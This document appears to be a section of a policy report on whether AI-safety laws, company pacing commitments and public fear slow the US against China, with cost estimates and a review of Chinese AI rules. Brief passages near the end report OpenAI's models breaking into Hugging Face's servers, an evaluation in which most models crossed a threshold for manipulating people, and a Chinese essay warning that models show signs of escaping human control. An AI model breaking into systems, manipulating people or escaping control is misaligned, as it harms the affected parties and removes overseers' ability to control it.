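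Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what a lead is for. A better model doesn't build drones or train soldiers, and the country with the best model may not be the one that uses AI most widely. Bauschard also warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it is too late. If a small Chinese lead would do less harm than Amodei fears, America could safely slow down more than he allows.

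### How rivals, Washington and Beijing replied

Musk replied within an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed soon afterwards, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, followed that evening. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He had also ruled out a stock market listing that year because OpenAI had too much safety work to do. None of them said by how many weeks they would slow down. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law, and Amodei asked Washington for a waiver.

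President Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, adding that "negative forces" were talking about things that would not happen. On September 14 he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, called the warnings a hoax, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. His administration later moved somewhat closer to the companies' position. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord on superintelligence had backed steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

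On September 12, Sacks promoted the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. But he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The next day he told them that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible", though he thought they also feared being sued over a cyberattack. His openness to a voluntary slowdown fits badly with his warning about China, because if a slowdown lets China catch up, it does so whether a company chooses it or the government orders it.

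Critics elsewhere also suspected Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to go public. Karpf favoured regulation but did not want the industry to write it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

Chinese commentators thought the plan would hurt China. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). It also accused him of protecting his business (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fear-mongering". Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University,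 told Chen that countries should not use AI governance to lock in their existing advantages (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026).

Leavy and the Global Times were reacting to different parts of the same plan. Slower American laboratories would help Chinese ones catch up, while tighter controls on chips and copying would hold them back. The net effect depends mostly on how well the controls work. But the Chinese complaint has a basis in Amodei's text, since he would let American companies slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

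That condition also makes an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington would have to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's attitude could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

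### What Anthropic gave up in November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow.

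Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that this delayed some launches. The company had postponed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

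Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is a smaller sacrifice against China, where six weeks would be 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a 12-month one. In 2025 Amodei had suggested using up 25% of the lead.

Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. This probably delays progress by much less than two weeks, because researchers can go on using the previous model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the new model doubled the speed of research and the previous one were no help at all, researchers would work at half speed for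 two weeks and lose one week of progress. On the same assumptions, the legal waiting period that Amodei wants for the whole industry, 60 to 90 days at first, would delay progress by at most 30 to 45 days for each new model.

Some critics thought this was far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated that if people lost control after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Investors did not seem worried about lost ground. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Google DeepMind did not appear to be holding back. The day before Amodei's announcement, it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

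Amodei still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argued that America had enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it had other ways to hold China back. He backed three bills for that purpose, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees with him on this point but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate.

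### Do the dates fit?

The pacing commitments came too late to explain how China caught up. DeepSeek's R1 had cut China's lag to about four months in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026, before the first commitment that September.

American progress also sped up in the months around that commitment. The best ECI score rose from 161.3 in April, with GPT-5.5 Pro, to 174 in November, with Fable 5.2. The usual rate of 14 points a year would have added fewer than eight points in those six and a half months, but the score rose by almost 13. However, Anthropic had probably done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before September, and the model it postponed will not begin pretraining until January 2027 at the earliest. Fable 5.2's score therefore can't be used to judge whether pacing slows progress, because any slowdown will appear in 2027.

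Ordinary caution, such as safety testing, predates pacing. If it delayed every American model by two months, China's lag would always be two months shorter than it would otherwise be. That could help explain why the lag is seven months and not nine, but the delays would have had to grow to explain why it fell from more than a year to several months. The best-documented delays shrank, from about seven months for GPT-4 to 15 weeks between Mythos reaching Anthropic's staff and the release of Fable 5. These are only two cases, and companies rarely publish the date on which they finish a model, but growing caution seems an unlikely cause of the fall.

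Sacks and Huang could reply that American progress might have been even faster without safety precautions. Record scores in November don't rule this out, because nobody can observe a 2026 in which American companies took none. But the documented delays give some idea of how much time was at stake. Restricting Mythos delayed the public frontier by eight weeks at most. If safety work had delayed every American release by that much, then without that work Kimi K3 would have been about seven months behind instead of about five.

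Staff and chips devoted to safety are harder to count, because they can slow research without delaying any particular release. The formula for converting compute into months gives a rough figure. If a company spends a share s of its compute on safety, and g is again the yearly growth in training compute, the cost is

months lost = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

If a developer's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, using 10% of it for safety delays the developer by about 0.8 months, and using 20% by about 1.8 months. The delay would stay the same from year to year unless the share grew. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but the team reportedly never received it.

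Safety research can also speed up development. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method later made ChatGPT useful enough for a mass audience.

### When the best models stay private

Withholding an American model makes China look closer to the United States than it is, because public rankings leave the model out. Chinese models gain a little over one ECI point a month. If every American company stopped releasing models for three months, the visible gap would shrink by about three and a half points, even if the companies kept improving their private models at the same rate. A Chinese company might win some of their customers, who can only buy models that are on sale. But the American companies would still have the stronger models and could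 use them for research.

Chinese developers can't collect answers for distillation from a model that is not on sale, so an American delay can slow them too. If half of each delay passed on to them, the eight-week delay that Mythos's restriction may have caused would have narrowed the gap by only four weeks. Nobody has measured the actual share, and it is probably smaller when a competing model of similar ability is on sale, as GPT-5.5 Pro was from late April. Secrecy also doesn't stop rivals from learning that something is possible, and that knowledge was enough for the Brown graduates once they had OpenAI's paper.

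Some of the delay may protect the American lead. Anthropic spent part of its six weeks making its weights harder to steal, and a Chinese developer that stole the weights of the best American model would catch up at once. If theft would erase a six-month lead, a six-week delay has to lower the chance of theft by 23 percentage points to save as much time, on average, as it loses. For a 12-month lead, the figure is 12 points. Either would be a large reduction for six weeks' work, but the same weeks also went into alignment, and better security would protect later models too.

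## Safety laws and public fear of AI in the United States and Europe

Apart from the June ban, American companies imposed the delays described so far on themselves. Huang and Sacks worry more that fear among voters and officials will lead to safety laws, blocked data centres and a general reluctance to use AI. The cost of the laws is the easiest of these effects to estimate. In late 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety laws would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. By the formula for converting compute into months, 2% would change China's lag by about five days.

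### What the safety laws require

California was the first American state to put broad safety duties on developers of advanced AI, according to National Law Review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a tenth of that, so a company that had trained nothing larger would not be covered.

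A covered company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The company has to publish a summary of its tests for these risks with each new frontier model, and every three months it has to send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

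SB 53 does not make companies wait for permission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), describes a "very light-touch approach". Companies must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard they must meet. Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

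New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new state office and share its running costs.

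The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission while still building them, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission had no power to punish violations for the first year, but since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have a model taken off the European market. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, far more than California's maximum. But the office prefers to settle problems in technical talks with companies, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

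The EU did postpone a different part of the act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that companies got more time to comply with rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education and policing. The duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed in place.

| Law | Who has to comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |
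| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mainly suppliers and users of AI for sensitive decisions | December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, safety parts of products | Mainly makers of products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Mainly organisations that use AI for decisions about people | Never (repealed) |
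| Colorado SB 189 | Mainly organisations that use AI for decisions about people | January 1, 2027 |

None of the duties in the table applied yet in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 cut China's lag to about four months. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for six and a half months and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone. Safety laws therefore can't explain how China caught up, though they could still affect what happens next.

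### Laws for people who use AI

The 1,200 state laws that Sacks fears would probably deal mostly with problems other than catastrophe. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions about people would have had to check every year whether it discriminated. They would also have had to tell people about the AI and let them appeal.

Colorado never enforced its original AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement on May 14, 2026, before the original was due to take effect on June 30, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law still requires documentation and gives consumers rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. A lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

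Laws like this can be expensive because so many organisations have to comply. The American Enterprise Institute reports California's own estimate for its rules on automated decisions, which is $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. The state assumed that a programmer would need 240 to 360 hours, at $91.14 an hour, to make the necessary changes. Google could easily afford this, but a small clinic might decide to do without AI. If, for illustration, 100,000 businesses had to do the same work, they would spend $2.2 billion to $3.3 billion in total. By comparison, Alexander estimates the cost of safety testing at $25 million for each of the handful of leading developers.

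### Washington's bills and the June order

President Trump tried to get rid of state AI laws before most of them had taken effect. On December 11, 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, 2026).

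Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk and require independent audits of developers. The Foundation for American Innovation points out an unusual provision that would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). In September Senate negotiators drafted another bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These bills would end the patchwork of state laws that Sacks complains about, but they would also bring the country closer to the "FDA for AI" he warned against.

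The federal government has already restricted access to AI models without any of these bills. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reported. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30. It had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

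This is the best example of fear of AI holding back an American company. The order lasted 18 days, more than three times the five days that Alexander's estimate implies for safety laws. It may also have slowed research at Anthropic, since some of its staff lost access to its best models. But customers could still buy GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about as capable, so the best publicly available AI did not get worse. Fortune (2026) wrote that when the order ended, Anthropic had effectively restored the status quo of two weeks earlier.

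No state safety law played a part in the order, which came from an administration that wanted less regulation. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic its release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. The FRONTIER Act might make such improvised orders less likely. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe only under the act, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the restriction.

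### How Alexander gets to 2%

Alexander first estimates the cost of testing whether a model can do things like hack infrastructure or help build a biological weapon. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, do similar tests, and he guesses that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million. He allows $25 million for a big company because it pays higher salaries. He expects OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

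Alexander then asked people who work at AI laboratories whether that was realistic. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff time and delay, and suggested 1% of the training cost instead. He added another 1% for the outside audits and location-reporting chips he expected safety advocates to demand next, for a total of 2%.

He assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If safety laws raise the cost of an American training run by 2%, the same budget buys a run that is 10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8 times as big as China's. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the lost time is

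months lost = 12 × ln(1.02) / ln(4.5) ≈ 0.16

or about five days. If the laws added 10% instead, the loss would be 0.76 months, or about three weeks. China's measured lag averages seven months.

### Where the estimate could go wrong

The 2% depends heavily on how much a training run costs. If the next big run costs $1 billion rather than $25 billion, $25 million of testing adds 2.5% to the cost. Multiplying that by ten for staff time and complexity, as the laboratory employees' answer implies, gives 25%, or almost two months. That is probably too high, because a cheaper run would not need ten times as much paperwork per dollar. But the 1% is only the impression of some people in the industry, and SB 53 is too new to have much of a record.

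Companies would do much of this work without a law, so only the extra work counts as a cost of the law. According to the RAISE Act, the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, and both states accept a company's ordinary technical report on a new model if it contains the required information. Anthropic supported SB 53, presumably because it was already doing most of what the bill required. Extra spending may not reduce companies' compute if they are short of chips and power rather than money.

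Alexander's method works less well for delay. A two-week wait sets a company back two weeks, however rich it is, which is about three times the time lost to a 2% increase in costs. SB 53 lets companies publish their reports on the day they release a model, so it adds a delay only if they finish the paperwork late. A licence could take much longer. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review most new drugs in about ten months. If every American model had to wait that long, Kimi K3 would have come out about five months before the American models it matched, instead of five months after them. The American companies would still have had those models in their laboratories, unless the licence also covered internal use. Even so, Sacks's warning about an FDA for AI is strongest here, and Alexander's percentages don't refute it.

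Sacks is also right that small burdens can add up. If all 50 states passed safety laws and each added a separate 1%, American developers would lose about four months. Alexander considers that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that there may be ten such burdens. He agrees that this could change the outcome of a close race but does not calculate the delay. Ten separate burdens of 10% would delay developers by almost eight months, which is longer than China's average lag.

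But states tend to copy each other's safety laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. A company can mostly reuse its California safety plan in New York, so complying with the second law costs far less than complying with the first. Compliance becomes expensive when states require different tests or set different waiting periods, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte gives as a reason for a single national standard.

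Stricter laws have been proposed sooner than Alexander expected. Within a year of his essay, both houses of Congress were considering a federal power to stop a model, which he had not included in his second 1%. How much that power would slow developers depends almost entirely on how often officials use it. If they never do, it costs a few lawyers' salaries, but a three-month suspension could delay a developer by up to three months.

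The state laws place a lighter burden on small developers. SB 53 applies only to companies that train very large models. Those with revenue below $500 million don't have to publish a safety plan, but they must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act would impose much the same requirements on small frontier developers. Writing these reports probably costs little compared with training a model with 10^26 operations.

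Alexander also argues that safety laws could help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their weights from theft, and tracking chips would make smuggling harder. The security benefit is probably small, since a company can comply with SB 53 by honestly describing poor security. Chip tracking could matter much more, but no safety law had introduced it. Alexander's second argument is that light rules now could prevent a disaster that would lead frightened politicians to pass much harsher ones, as happened to aviation after September 11. The June order gives this argument some support. Officials were worried about one model's hacking ability and had no agreed procedure for dealing with it, so they used export controls.

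### Does fear keep Americans from using AI?

Huang worries less about the cost of training AI than about people being too scared to use it. In July he said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than the catastrophes people warn about, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. In the survey that Sacks cited at Davos, 83% of Chinese respondents were optimistic, compared with 39% of Americans. Bove adds that another long-running survey, the Edelman Trust Barometer, found Americans more pessimistic than most of the world in 2025.

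Attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to its use, though. The Stanford report with the 83% and 39% figures also included a McKinsey survey of companies. In 2024, North American companies were more likely than those in Greater China to say they used AI, although the share in Greater China was rising faster. If distrust strongly discouraged business use, a 44-point difference in optimism should have put American companies well behind. But the survey counts a company as a user even if only one department has tried AI, so China could still be ahead in factories or in how intensively companies use it.

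Optimism may be a result of adoption as well as a cause. People who have seen new technology improve their lives have good reason to expect further improvements, and many people in China have seen this happen over the past 30 years.

It is also unclear what the pessimists fear, because a question about benefit and harm lumps together extinction, unemployment, fake videos and cheating at school. Swanson reports that in July 2026 some 200 economists and leading figures in AI, including 16 Nobel prize winners, warned in a letter that AI could put people out of work on a large scale. An office worker who refuses to help introduce AI is more likely to be worried about unemployment than about a rogue superintelligence. Huang dismisses both fears as nonsense, but the distinction matters a lot in judging whether concern about AI safety, rather than worry about jobs, is to blame.

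Slower adoption could eventually hold back models too, because companies that sell less AI have less money for chips and learn less from customers. If public fear cut American developers' compute by 10%, it would set them back about three weeks. Most of the damage would be in applications, which model leaderboards don't measure.

### Why people oppose data centres

Public opposition to data centres could delay AI development the most, because training needs them. People usually object to the local effects. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a huge data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The same month, St. Charles, Missouri, where residents had worried about a project near the city's drinking water wells, halted new data centres for a year.

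Politicians from both parties have taken up the issue. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted to stop utilities from passing the costs of data centres on to residents. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, called for a national moratorium in December 2025. He said it would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI, a concern that has more to do with jobs and the power of the very rich than with utility bills. Of these cases, his comes closest to Sacks's link between pessimism about AI and blocked construction.

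Even Swanson, who blames "fashionable AI fears" for New York's moratorium, replies that companies are building their own power plants, that they have agreed to protect other customers from higher bills, and that they recycle their water. These replies would not address a fear that AI might kill everyone.

The two kinds of worry can still reinforce each other. A resident who already dislikes AI has less reason to put up with a data centre's noise and higher bills, and would probably tolerate them more readily from a hospital. Pollsters could separate the two worries by asking opponents whether they would accept a data centre that cost them nothing and used no local water, then asking those who still said no for their reasons.

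So far, opposition has not stopped the boom in AI infrastructure. Swanson expects American companies to invest more than $6 trillion in it over five years. A company that can't build in New York can often build in another state with some delay, though waiting for a grid connection is a problem in many places. If local opposition kept 10% of American training compute from opening, it would again set the United States back about three weeks. A national moratorium that froze training compute for a year would set it back by up to a year, which is longer than its current lead. No other measure discussed here could plausibly put China ahead by itself.

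### The best case for Huang and Sacks

Their argument is strongest as a warning about the future, and about applications more than models. Alexander agrees with them on more than he seems to. He thinks China is most likely to win in applications, by putting slightly worse models into factories, drones and schools while America argues about the rules. He also thinks that laws like Colorado's, which he doesn't regard as safety laws, could scare off small users and kill start-ups.

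Huang could answer that voters don't separate their fears so neatly. If the people who build AI keep saying that it might end the world, the public may come to distrust all of it. It then becomes easier for legislators to pass rules on hiring software and for councils to reject data centres. Each of these decisions looks minor, and some have nothing to do with catastrophe, but warnings about catastrophe would have contributed to all of them. Alexander's 2% would then be far too low, because he counts only what safety advocates ask for, not how other people use the public's fear.

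The mechanism is plausible, but each step needs evidence. Companies that turned AI down would have to cite fear of catastrophe more often than cost, errors or legal risk. Public support for rules on ordinary uses of AI would have to rise after prominent warnings, which pollsters could check by comparing answers from before and after Amodei's September essay.

If Colorado's SB 189 takes effect in January as planned, researchers can measure the last step, from rules to lost adoption, by comparing how fast businesses there adopt AI with how fast similar businesses do in states without such a law. In Europe, they can measure how much later American companies release a model than they do at home. If that delay grows after August 2026, it would suggest that the Commission's new powers are slowing releases. The delay would affect European customers, though, and an American laboratory could keep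 training its next model in the meantime.

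## Safety rules and safety practice in China

Since August 2023, a Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has usually had to let officials test it first. California, New York and the European Union ask developers for reports but don't make them wait for approval. This is evidence against the idea that China moves fast because it does not worry about AI. But Chinese officials mostly check whether a chatbot says anything politically unacceptable, so Chinese developers could still be saving time by doing less work to prevent catastrophes.

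### Getting a chatbot approved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, sets rules for chatbots in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures forbid violent, obscene and false content and require chatbots' answers to reflect "core socialist values". Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* explains.

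In practice, China's registration rules cover nearly all public chatbots and image generators, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. The Cyberspace Administration of China then asks for a second, much harder registration of the model itself. The company submits its own safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens accounts so that officials, or agencies working for them, can test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.

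A national standards committee set out the registration requirements in February 2024. A company needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. Many of the permitted questions are on sensitive subjects, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a safety standard that supports the same registrations.

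CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, for political censorship. When asked questions in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points on average, as many as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot may have concentrated on its home audience because the measures apply only to services offered in China. Chinese-language training data may also contain more of the official view.

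### How long approval takes

The CAC publishes no processing times. The website Toolnavs gives three to six months and Longterm Wiki gives two to four, but neither is a strong source. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, five and a half months later, which is within Toolnavs's range. But Baidu was among the first companies through the process, and the measures were not yet in force for most of that time.

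There is also no good figure for how much the registration procedure burdens developers. By August 2024, 190 models had passed, and the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) promised to simplify the procedure and "reduce compliance costs for enterprises". The CAC doesn't publish failures. Bit Wise quotes a May 2024 estimate that about 45% of China's 305 models had registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have applied.

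If registration delayed every Chinese model by three months, removing it would cut China's average lag from seven months to four. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a company can launch abroad while it waits for approval at home, and the lag is usually measured from the first release anywhere. It is also unclear whether a new version of an approved chatbot must repeat the whole procedure.

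The April 2023 draft of the rules was stricter than the final version. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, the draft would have required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch and to use only "true and accurate" training data. Baidu, Xiaomi and other companies objected. Three months later the CAC limited the assessments to services that could influence the public, and asked only for effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted services that are not offered to the public in China, so a developer can train and test a model internally without asking the CAC.

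### The crackdown of 2020–2022

The Chinese government had recently shown that it would accept large losses at its own technology companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, and removed the taxi app Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games a week. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

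Officials were worried about monopolies, financial risk and data leaving the country, not about AI causing a catastrophe. Regulators created the algorithm registry in the same period, in March 2022, partly because of public anger at online shops that charged customers different prices and at apps that exploited delivery workers, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

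The crackdown may have slowed Chinese AI too, since it left companies like Alibaba with less money and more reason to be cautious just before ChatGPT appeared. Beijing relaxed the crackdown around the end of 2022. China's lag fell sharply over the next two years, and recovery from the crackdown could explain some of that.

It is hard to say how much the crackdown on Chinese technology companies slowed the country's AI development. ChatGPT also caught Google unprepared, and Google had faced no crackdown. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which did a lot to close the gap with American companies, were both founded in 2023, after the worst of the crackdown was over. It may even have helped them, if it drove engineers and investors out of online shopping and games and into AI.

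### What officials say about catastrophe

Chinese officials have become more concrete about catastrophic risks since early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. In February 2025, China launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects speeches by Chinese leaders, including a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI, a Californian institute, wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs.

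The most detailed official document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025 and again on September 14, 2026. It classifies risks and recommends technical and administrative measures against them, according to Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). The third edition covers autonomous agents, hacking by frontier models and recursive self-improvement, as The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports. These were also Amodei's main worries in the essay he had published two days earlier. The committee must have done most of the drafting before then, so Chinese experts had presumably identified these subjects independently.

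On November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. Wang also said the agency would push developers to disclose risks and report incidents. National Business Daily also records promises of transition periods, lower compliance costs and "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under close supervision with more room for mistakes. The next day Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, noted that the country still had no national AI law. The agency had already promised in July to speed up work on one, according to Sina, and the government had first put such a law on its annual legislative plan in 2023.

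On November 16, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance") by an author using the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people never intended and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

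The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes and attacks on water and power systems. Qing Yuan also asked governments to leave industry room to experiment, criticised export controls, and did not suggest slowing down. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But Qiushi's editors evidently stood by the sentence, since their website repeated it on November 27.

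Zhong Yan had been clearer about priorities in a July article on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Writing after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Zhong said that loss of control was increasingly seen as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. Zhong thought Europe's strict rules were bad for innovation and that America gave safety too little attention.

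| Rule or statement | Date | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules | March 2022 | Yes, they must register algorithms |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes, they must control content and get public services assessed and registered |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No, it is guidance |
| Planning agency's announcement | November 2026 | No, it promises a law |
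| Qiushi essay | November 2026 | No, it is commentary |

Neither binding rule requires a company to check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. Regulators are still mainly concerned with content, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July.

### What Chinese companies do

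Some Chinese researchers test for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", beyond which developers should take stronger precautions, and "red lines", which no model should cross. The laboratory then assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, found the results similar to those of Western laboratories. Commercial developers do not have to use the framework.

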